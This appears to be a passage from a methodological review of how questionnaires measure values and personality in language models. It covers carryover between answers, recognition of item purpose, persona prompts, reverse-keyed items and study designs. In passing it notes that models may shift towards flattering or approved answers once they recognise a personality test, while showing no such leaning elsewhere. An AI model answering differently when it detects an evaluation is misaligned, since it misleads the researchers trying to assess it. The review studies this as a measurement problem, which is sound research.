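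In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a questionnaire with three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as one who thinks it important to take care of those close to them, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how much they are like that person. The researchers put all 57 items in one prompt and told the models not to explain their ratings, so each model wrote its ratings one after another, with the earlier ones in its context. They repeated this 300 times with each of several instructions.

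They then calculated how the 19 values correlated across the 300 runs and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. For runs at a temperature of 0.7, the table shows the sum of squared distances between each map and one based on 53,472 people, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Model | Plain instructions | Answer as a named person | Answer as someone with one stated value |
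|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With plain instructions, the models tended either to answer almost identically in every run or to contradict themselves on items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat a model as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. Their result also shows that putting all the items in one context isn't enough to produce a human-like structure. A model that answers almost identically every time, like the one that was always the trusting speaker, leaves no variation between sessions for the items to share.

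Adding a sentence such as "Answer as a person that is obeying all rules and laws" gave the best match. The sentence named only one value, but it changed the ratings of all the others. The named value was rated highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite lowest. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the ratings followed roughly the same wave around the circle.

That wave is enough to produce the human pattern. Give each value an angle on the circle, and suppose that when the instruction names the value at angle a, the value at angle θ gets a score of cos(θ − a). If the instructions name values all around the circle equally often, the correlation between two values across runs is

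r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the way round at 0, and opposites at close to −1. A map of these correlations is a circle. So the human-like structure required the researchers to vary which value they named, and the models to have learned which values go with it. Neither condition requires the model to hold any of the values.

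Format copying can't explain the circle, because the researchers subtracted each run's average rating before comparing values. A model that repeated one number throughout would have scored zero on all 19 values. It is harder to say how much the earlier ratings contributed, because the instruction stayed in the model's context for the whole questionnaire and could have shaped every rating directly.

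Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, came closer to separating the effect of the instruction from that of the answers. They gave seven models a 40-item values questionnaire and five other questionnaires on topics such as personality, everyday behaviour and donations to charity. In one condition, a description at the start of the prompt told the model that it was a person who greatly valued power, tradition or something else. In another, the model saw only a values questionnaire filled in by a model that had been given the description.

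The team then checked whether the links between values and behaviour resembled those in studies of people. The table gives the average correlation between the models' pattern of links and the human pattern.

| Model | Description only | Completed questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.51 | 0.48 |
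| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.17 |

In four of the models, a set of earlier answers had almost as much effect as an explicit description of the person, or slightly more. This carryover from one questionnaire to another produced correlations that a psychologist would normally read as evidence that values guide behaviour. The other three models made little use of the completed questionnaire. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at using such implicit information, but Qwen3-235B doesn't fit this, since it matched the human pattern best in their main experiment and worst here.

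### Recognising the questionnaire

Carryover requires an earlier answer in the context, so starting a new session for every item prevents it. But answers can also agree because the model recognises what each item is about, and new sessions don't prevent that. For example, the model can recognise the topic of "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" from the word "forgiving", even with no earlier answers in the context.

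Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested for the same traits and values using both established questionnaires and 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and advice columns. Each request had five possible replies. In earlier research, people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, which showed which replies appealed to people with a given trait. Song and colleagues measured how probable each reply was for eight open models.

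One measure is how much of the variation in a model's item scores depends on which trait each item measures. This share is high if, say, a model rates all the statements about kindness highly and all the statements about power low. It averaged 0.53 for the 40-item values questionnaire, compared with 0.23 when the trait labels are shuffled at random. For a 44-item Big Five questionnaire it was 0.49, compared with 0.09 for shuffled labels. For the values in the realistic replies it was about 0.04, the same as for shuffled labels.

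When the team used people's ratings of the replies instead of the models' probabilities, values explained 0.084 of the variation, against 0.023 by chance, so the replies did contain some structure. This effect is much smaller than the models' figures for the questionnaires, which suggests that some of the drop from 0.53 reflects how messy realistic situations are, for people as well as models.

The measure may also have hidden some structure. The probability of a whole reply depends on its length, style and wording, which can easily affect it more than the value the reply expresses. The team showed that the five replies weren't outlandish, since the best of them typically came fourth out of 15 when ranked with ten that the model had written itself. Adjusting for length also didn't bring the models' rankings of values into line with those from the questionnaires. But replies that express the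 same value can still differ in many other ways, so the result is better evidence that the structure is weak than that there is none.

To find out why the questionnaires gave such tidy results, Song and colleagues showed models an item and a trait definition, then asked whether the item measured that trait. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the established items and 0.09 on the realistic ones, where 1 is perfect. The team then rewrote all 84 items of two questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

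After the rewriting, the share of variation explained by the traits fell in all eight models on the Big Five questionnaire, from 0.49 to 0.24 overall. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, and in five of the eight models, which could be due to chance (P = 0.078). The rewriting had not disguised the values items very well, as the models' score for recognising the value behind an item fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.68 for the Big Five.

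Recognising which trait an item measures is a normal part of answering it. A forgiving person has to understand that "has a forgiving nature" is about forgiveness before agreeing with it, and an item that nobody could connect with its trait would be useless. Recognition becomes a problem when a model gives the approved answer to anything that looks like a kindness item but shows no tendency towards kindness elsewhere.

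Some of this may come from post-training. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions on the values questionnaire. Post-training raised the share of variation explained by the values from 0.42 to 0.61 with the original wording, but left it at 0.45 with the rewritten items. All four pairs showed this contrast, though four is too few for a firm conclusion. The team found no consistent pattern of this kind for the Big Five.

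A retest in a new session can reveal carryover but not recognition, because a model that responds to familiar wording will give the same score again.

### Steady scores in new sessions

Several studies have found that models answer consistently even when no earlier answer could have influenced them. In the largest, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. They asked each question independently, in 625 versions of the circumstances, and converted the answers into scores on ten of Schwartz's values. They report 150,000 queries per model, but their total of 31.8 million works out to 300,000 per model.

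Of the 21 models that the paper describes in detail, 11 had profiles that varied less across the different circumstances than people within any one country differ from each other. The models' profiles were also far from the human average. GPT-4o was 0.95 from the average person, while two people typically differ by 0.53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values of their own, which training has "crystallized" into a narrow core.

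The compactness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study scored each question by averaging over the probabilities that the model gave to all the options, rather than using a single answer. The model with a new speaker each session would give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time it was asked a question about trust in isolation. Its average score would never change, so it would look perfectly stable despite having no leaning.

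The distance from the human average is more convincing. Arbitrary answers should not put so many models on the same side of that average, and carryover can't explain this because each question was independent. This is good evidence that the models have default answers that come from their weights. However, these defaults are firmer in some models than in others. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied about four times as much as those from GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that values become more concentrated as models advance.

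The defaults are also firmer for some values than for others. The 625 versions combined different levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. Descriptions of social norms significantly changed the scores on eight of the ten values, and descriptions of hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, excitement and pleasure changed most, while scores for concern for other people hardly changed. In one demonstration, a prompt alone raised the importance of power for a Qwen model from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1. A default can therefore be very repeatable and still change as soon as someone describes a different situation.

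Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, varied the questions. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, then checked them. Some were paraphrases of each other, and others asked about different sides of one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They also compared answers across languages, and multiple-choice answers with short essays. The large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. This is better evidence of an attitude than matching answers to a repeated prompt, which could just be a reaction to its wording.

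The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This could mean that models, like people, have firmer views on some topics than others, but part of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. Among the American questions in English, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that said yes to everything would therefore have looked almost perfectly consistent about Thanksgiving and much less so about euthanasia. Yes-saying can't explain the whole difference, because the models were also less consistent on controversial topics across paraphrases of the same question, where "yes" normally keeps its meaning.

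Moore and colleagues also found base models more consistent than post-trained ones. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent within topics. This may not mean that it had firmer views, because consistency was measured by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each answer, and a model evenly split on every question would have had the best possible score.

Studies of assigned characters report even steadier results. In *Stable Personas*, seven models played people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and rated their own symptoms. The study ran 50 separate conversations for each combination of model, character and prompt. The assigned character accounted for 92% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between repeated runs accounted for less than 7%.

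But the description of the character was in the context each time the model rated itself. A model that has just read that it is often distracted can report being distracted without having a lasting trait. The comparison without any description reveals more about the models themselves. They rated themselves 14.7 out of 36 on average, a moderate level of symptoms. Three of the seven, acting as observers who saw only the models' written accounts of a typical workday, gave an average of 2.2. So even the default self-rating had little connection with what the models wrote.

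Scores can also be consistent but wrong. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* used descriptions of five real patients whose questionnaire scores doctors had published. It found near-identical scores in separate conversations, but all six models exaggerated the symptoms overall. The patient with the mildest symptoms had scored 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the models playing this patient scored between 4.08 and 5.37. Four of the six models also put the two most severe patients in the wrong order.

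The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variation in these scores, and the choice of patient for only 14%. Cutting the description from a full case history to a diagnosis, a few personal details and the frequency of symptoms made almost no difference. The models seem to have responded mainly to the diagnosis, giving the same picture of a severely ill patient each time. That would explain why the scores were both so repeatable and so inaccurate.

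### A default answer, a persona and an attitude

These studies measured three different kinds of stability. A *default answer* is what a model tends to say to a particular question when nothing in the prompt suggests a different answer. It comes from the weights and returns in every new session, as the independent answers to the World Values Survey did. A *restated persona* comes from the prompt. It looks stable because the researcher supplies the same description each time, and it should disappear when the description is removed. An *attitude that generalises* returns in new sessions too, but it also affects answers to new questions and behaviour in tasks that don't resemble a questionnaire.

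A model that calls itself trusting in 50 sessions out of 50 could do so for any of three reasons. It may have learned to approve of trust whenever a survey mentions it, its prompt may describe a trusting person, or it may really be more inclined than other models to accept what people tell it, for example when a customer asks for a refund without a receipt. Only the third would let a researcher predict the refund decision from the questionnaire.

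Song and colleagues tested whether personas change models' values in the ways that real groups of people differ. They told seven models to answer as an old or a young person, a man or a woman, someone on the political left or right, or someone with more or less education. They then compared the changes in the models' values with differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. Their measure is 1 when the changes have the same pattern as the human differences, 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

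| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Realistic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the models' values in the direction that the survey of people would suggest, but the changes were more than three times as large as the human differences. In the realistic replies, the changes had no overall relation to the human differences. The personas did affect these replies, but their questionnaire scores would not have helped predict how.

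Yehudai and colleagues report results more favourable to personas. Their descriptions of a person's values carried over to other measures, including a game in which the player weighs their own gain against a donation to charity. The match with people was closest in this game, with an average correlation of 0.78. But these measures were psychological tests, most of which asked for ratings of statements, and the description was in the prompt throughout. A persona may therefore carry over well between tests whose purpose is easy to recognise but poorly to an ordinary request for advice.

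The distinction matters most when the questionnaire is about the model's own welfare. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment and in conversation. They also gave the models a questionnaire on aspects of a good life, such as autonomy and a sense of purpose, and varied the prompt without changing its meaning. Stated preferences and choices often agreed, more so in some models than in others. The questionnaire answers were inconsistent across these prompts. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

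If the study had used only one version of the prompt, consistent answers about purpose and autonomy could have looked like a report of a lasting condition. Someone might then have argued that the model was doing well, or badly, and that its developer should act on this. High agreement among the items would not have strengthened that argument, because a model that adopted a single persona for one session would also answer consistently.

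A model whose answers change may still have something to report, because a person's mood also differs from one conversation to the next. But a sense of purpose in life should not depend on which of two equivalent prompts introduces the question. The agreement between stated preferences and choices is more informative than the questionnaire, because the choices were a different kind of task, and repeating a familiar survey answer would not have been enough to produce that agreement.

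## Study designs that separate agreement from attitude

A researcher can combine most of the checks from the experiments so far in one study of a short scale. Suppose the scale has ten statements about trusting other people, five direct and five reverse-keyed, and the model rates each from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"). The researcher then flips the ratings on the reverse-keyed statements, so a higher score always means more trust.

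| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each item in its own session, then all ten in one | Carryover, in the separate sessions | Similar answers because the model recognises the topic |
| Repeat the ten-item session many times in shuffled orders | A result that depends on one order | Agreement that starts afresh in every session |
| Compare direct and reversed items | Repetition of one scale position | Misreading of negative statements |
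| Plant answers for and against the model's usual position | A default too firm for one answer to move | Whether it matters who gave the answer |
| Attribute the same planted answers to someone else | An effect of the text alone, if the results differ | Which cue to authorship the model used |
| Reword the items and write unfamiliar ones | A habit tied to well-known wording | Approval of trust in any questionnaire |
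| Set a task that involves trust, in a separate session | A leaning that appears only in questionnaires | Other reasons for the same behaviour |

A researcher might ask each of ten items alone in 50 new sessions, then run 50 sessions that each include all ten items, at the same temperature. If the two sets of scores differ, the conversation history had an effect, but that history contains both the earlier questions and the model's answers. Another 50 sessions could show the earlier questions without any answers. If the scores moved just as far in those sessions, the questions alone would explain the shift.

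### What shuffling averages out

If every session opens with "You distrust people", that statement may influence all the answers that follow. Shuffling the statements gives each one the same chance of coming first, so the effects of particular positions average out over many sessions. Shuffling does not remove effects that occur in every order, such as a shift towards flattering answers once the model recognises a personality test. It also does not stop the model from fitting later answers to earlier ones within each session.

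In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the items given to models playing particular people. Each model rated itself five times on 18 items covering six traits, with the items in a new random order each time, and the team took the median of the five scores for each trait. For 75 fictional characters and public figures, all five scores were identical in 61% of cases and within a third of a point of each other in 78%. The largest gap was 2.67 points on the five-point scale.

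Some of this steadiness is unsurprising, because every prompt included the description of the person and the temperature never exceeded 0.25. The shuffling is also hard to interpret, because the team called the model separately for each item and the paper doesn't say whether those calls included the earlier answers. If they did not, the order could not have affected the answers, and the median only smoothed out random variation.

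If the earlier answers were in view, the median would limit the influence of one unusual order, but it could also hide a split between sessions. For example, the model in the mixture account continues each session as a speaker who agrees with either 90% or 10% of the statements, so its score in any one session is usually close to one of those figures. The median of five sessions falls in whichever group has at least three of them, so it is almost never near the true average of 50%. A second set of five sessions would give a median in the other group half the time.

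This model's scores on ten yes-or-no statements have a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across sessions. Taking the median of five sessions reduces that only to about 36 points, while taking the mean reduces it to 18. With enough sessions, the mean will show that the model has no overall leaning. But Cronbach's alpha over the same sessions will stay at about 0.95 however many there are, because averaging the scores doesn't change the agreement within each session. A plot of all the session scores would show the two groups.

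### What reversed items can reveal

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) compared models' answers to a 68-item survey about work with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models answered as 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about each, such as age, education and position. The audit covered 47 ordinary language models and 14 *decision models*, a new kind that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing text.

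Thirteen of the items were reverse-keyed, which let the researchers measure *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, averaged the mean ratings of the direct and reversed items, and subtracted 0.5. A respondent who agrees with the direct statements and disagrees equally strongly with the reversed ones scores zero, while one who agrees with everything scores well above zero.

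On this index, the median ordinary model was only 0.21 human standard deviations above the employees, because two large errors nearly cancelled out. The median ordinary model's ratings were 1.20 standard deviations below the employees' on direct items and 1.40 above them on reversed items. The problem is clearer in the gap between direct and reversed ratings, which was 2.00 points for the employees and 1.20 for the median ordinary model. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of item separately as well as the index.

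Microsoft-Decision-1 had a gap of only 0.21. It rated "I usually resist new ideas" 3.86 out of 5 on average, compared with the employees' 1.86, and rated most negative statements as if they were positive. Its ratings of direct items were slightly below the employees', so it wasn't simply agreeing with everything. Solar Decide Flash came closer to agreeing with everything, with ratings more than three standard deviations above the employees' on both direct and negative items.

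Agreement with both direct and reversed statements could look like format copying in an ordinary chatbot, but it is unlikely to be copying in a decision model, because the model produces a separate set of probabilities for each item. The items are sent together in one request, but when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the request to one of these models, Tev1 4B, into three parts, 98% of its answers stayed the same. A model can therefore get reversed items wrong without an earlier answer to copy. In the ten-item study, only errors that become more common when the history is added would be evidence of copying.

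The ordinary models wrote all 68 answers in one text, so each answer could depend on the ones before it. The average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median ordinary model, 0.28 for the median decision model and 0.22 for the employees. Carryover would produce this difference, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that their design can't isolate it. The ordinary and decision groups consisted mostly of different models and received their prompts in different languages and through different services. GPT-6 Luna, the one model available in both forms, had almost the same average correlation in each, 0.24 when it wrote its answers and 0.23 as a decision model.

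The researchers had also made a scoring error in an earlier audit by reversing the employees' answers to the 13 items but not the models'. On "I usually resist new ideas", gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, close to the employees' 1.86, but the program compared it with their reversed score of 4.14. Correcting this raised the overall similarity score of all 36 models they rescored and moved gpt-5.4-mini from first place to tenth. They now recommend checking at least one reversed item whose answer is known.

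### A simple estimate of carryover

To measure carryover directly, the researcher can open each session with one of the direct statements and a planted answer. The answer is 5 in half of the sessions and 1 in the other half, and the model then rates the other nine statements in random order. Rotating the opening statement keeps the result from depending on any one of them. The estimate is

C = (M_agree − M_disagree) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

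where M_agree is the mean score of the later answers after a planted "agree" and M_disagree is the mean after a planted "disagree". A C of 0 means that the planted answer had no effect on average. A C of 1 means that it moved every later answer from one end of the scale to the other, and a negative C means that later answers moved away from it. The two-speaker model agrees with a later statement 82% of the time after "agree" and 18% after "disagree", so its C for the next answer is 0.64.

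The numbers in this table are invented:

| Later items, after scoring | Planted "agree" | Planted "disagree" | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| Reversed | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.30 |

Content consistency raises C for both kinds of item. Format copying raises C for direct items but lowers it for reversed ones, because a repeated 5 on a reversed item is scored as low trust. Suppose C is 0.40 for direct items and 0.20 for reversed ones. If each effect is equally strong on both kinds of item and the effects add together, content consistency is half the sum, (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30, and copying is half the difference, (0.40 − 0.20)/2 = 0.10. A model that only copied would have an average C of zero, so researchers should always calculate C separately for each kind of item.

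C can also hide a difference between the effects of the two planted answers. Suppose the mean score is 3.7 when the session opens with an unrelated statement, a planted "agree" raises it by 0.2 points, and a planted "disagree" lowers it by 1.0. This model usually leans towards trust, so a trusting answer adds little, and only the opposite answer shows how easily that leaning can be changed.

The estimate needs a margin of error. If the session averages within each condition have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then with 50 sessions per condition, the difference between conditions has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1 points. Dividing by the scale range of 4 gives C a standard error of 0.025, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.35. The interval accounts for random variation between sessions, but not for how the result might change with other statements or another way of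 planting the answer.

The researcher can then repeat the experiment with the same opening answer credited to another person. If C fell from 0.30 to 0.12, more than half of the effect would depend on who had supposedly given the answer, as it did when Wang and Koch changed the owner of a rating. The answer should stay in the same place in the conversation to avoid changing two cues to authorship at once.

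The nine later answers can also affect one another, so C includes indirect effects of the planted answer. A version with only one later item per session would measure the planted answer's direct effect.

### Reading carryover beside test-retest stability

C shows how far an earlier answer can move later ones, but not whether a model has a leaning of its own. For that, the researcher could have 20 models take the whole scale twice, in separate sessions with shuffled items and no planted answers, and correlate the two sets of scores. These figures are invented too:

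| C | Correlation between sessions | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | The models differ in lasting ways, and earlier answers matter little |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | The models differ in lasting ways, but an unusual answer can shift them |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | Most of the agreement within a session arises during that session |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | The answers are mostly noise, or all the models lean the same way |

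The last row can be read in two ways because the correlation could also be close to zero if all 20 models scored about 4 every time. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by checking the averages. A researcher with only one model can't calculate this correlation and has to look at how widely the model's scores vary from session to session.

A retest also has to change something, because repeating an identical prompt is a weak test of an attitude. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent 20 of the employee profiles to the decision models again on the same day. Ten of the 14 models returned identical or almost identical probabilities, and the other four repeated between 89% and 95% of their answers. This shows little random noise, but the researchers add that a same-day retest can't detect drift over weeks. Changing the order or wording makes the test harder, as does a later date if the provider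 has updated the model since.

### New wording and a different task

Paraphrases show whether an answer depends on the exact words of an item. Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write two new versions of each item and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. For example, "Worry about things" became "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues". These versions are easy to recognise as questions about anxiety, so the trust scale also needs items that don't mention trust, such as "You'd lend your bicycle to a neighbour you had just met."

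Newly written items also reduce the risk that the survey and its results were in a model's training data. The Lithuanian data have been public since 2020, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not test directly for memorisation. But they tested 13 decision models both with and without employee profiles, and 12 came closer to the employees' answers with the profiles. A model that had only memorised the average answers should have done as well without them.

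Even when the items are unfamiliar, the model still has to describe itself, so Zhang and colleagues added two other measures of the same six traits. In one, the model chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, with a preset score for each option. In the other, it answered 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, and a second model scored the replies. They tested the 75 characters and public figures and two sets of 100 people inferred from anonymous chatbot conversations. Self-ratings correlated with the situation choices at 0.69 to 0.80, depending on the set, and with the open replies at 0.59 to 0.71.

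Copying a scale position is unlikely to explain these correlations, because the tasks had such different formats. But the prompts for all three measures included the description of the person, which could have produced the agreement between them. For the characters and public figures, the self-ratings correlated at 0.95 with ratings by an online community when the prompt stated the traits, and at about 0.30 when it was based on the person's quotations alone. Zhang and colleagues use their measure to compare ways of describing a person, and don't claim that it shows how closely a model resembles a real person.

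What a model says it would do may also differ from what it does. A better test of the trust scale might be to give models the request for a refund without a receipt in new sessions, with no questionnaire and no description of a trusting person. If models with higher trust scores granted more refunds, the researcher would still have to check other explanations, such as a general habit of giving users what they ask for. If trust scores and refunds were unrelated, either the score or the task might be a poor measure of trust.

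### What counts as the baseline

Researchers disagree about whether to trust isolated or cumulative answers. Some ask each item separately to measure the model's own traits, without the influence of earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues call this the "Disney World test", because it leaves out the conversation that surrounds a model in real use. They give the example of a tutoring program designed to have a certain personality. Conversations with students might gradually change that personality, and a test without any history would miss the change.

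This is a good argument for testing models with a conversation history, but it doesn't justify any particular history. A student is unlikely to ask a tutor 119 personality questions before asking the one they care about, and Sandhan and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires may not represent all real conversations. A researcher could test whether tutoring changes the model's answers by adding one questionnaire item to the end of each of a set of real tutoring conversations, much as Kovač and colleagues did with chats about chess and other topics.

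Even an item given in isolation comes with context, including instructions, a set of options and often a hidden prompt from the provider. On the trust scale, isolated administration measures how a model answers each statement alone, while cumulative administration measures how it answers in the course of a questionnaire about trust. If a model averages 3.4 in isolation and 3.9 in a single session, both figures can be right.

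Whether to present items in isolation or cumulatively depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher comparing the default answers of two models should use isolated items, since carryover would mix the defaults with the effects of the first few answers. Cumulative administration more closely imitates a survey that people completed in one sitting, and their answers may contain carryover too. A researcher predicting how a model will behave in a product should use conversation history from that product.

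A reader can tell which of these a study measured only if the paper describes the conversation history. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) argue in *R.U.Psycho?* that much early work of this kind is not robust or reproducible outside the exact models and settings of each study, which are often poorly documented. Their software stores the models, prompt template, characters and questionnaire in one file so that others can repeat the experiment. Researchers should also record whether earlier questions, answers and reasoning stayed in the model's context, along with the number of sessions, the item orders and the temperature.

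Results also depend on the exact version of the model. In eight of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared, the newest model's answers resembled the employees' less than an earlier model's did, and in five of the ten the drop was larger than chance would explain. Results also vary with the method used to turn a model's output into an answer. The similarity score of one decision model, Jev 1.13, rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when they used its most probable rating instead of rounding its average rating. They advise choosing the method before calculating any scores, so that researchers cannot pick the one that gives the result they prefer.
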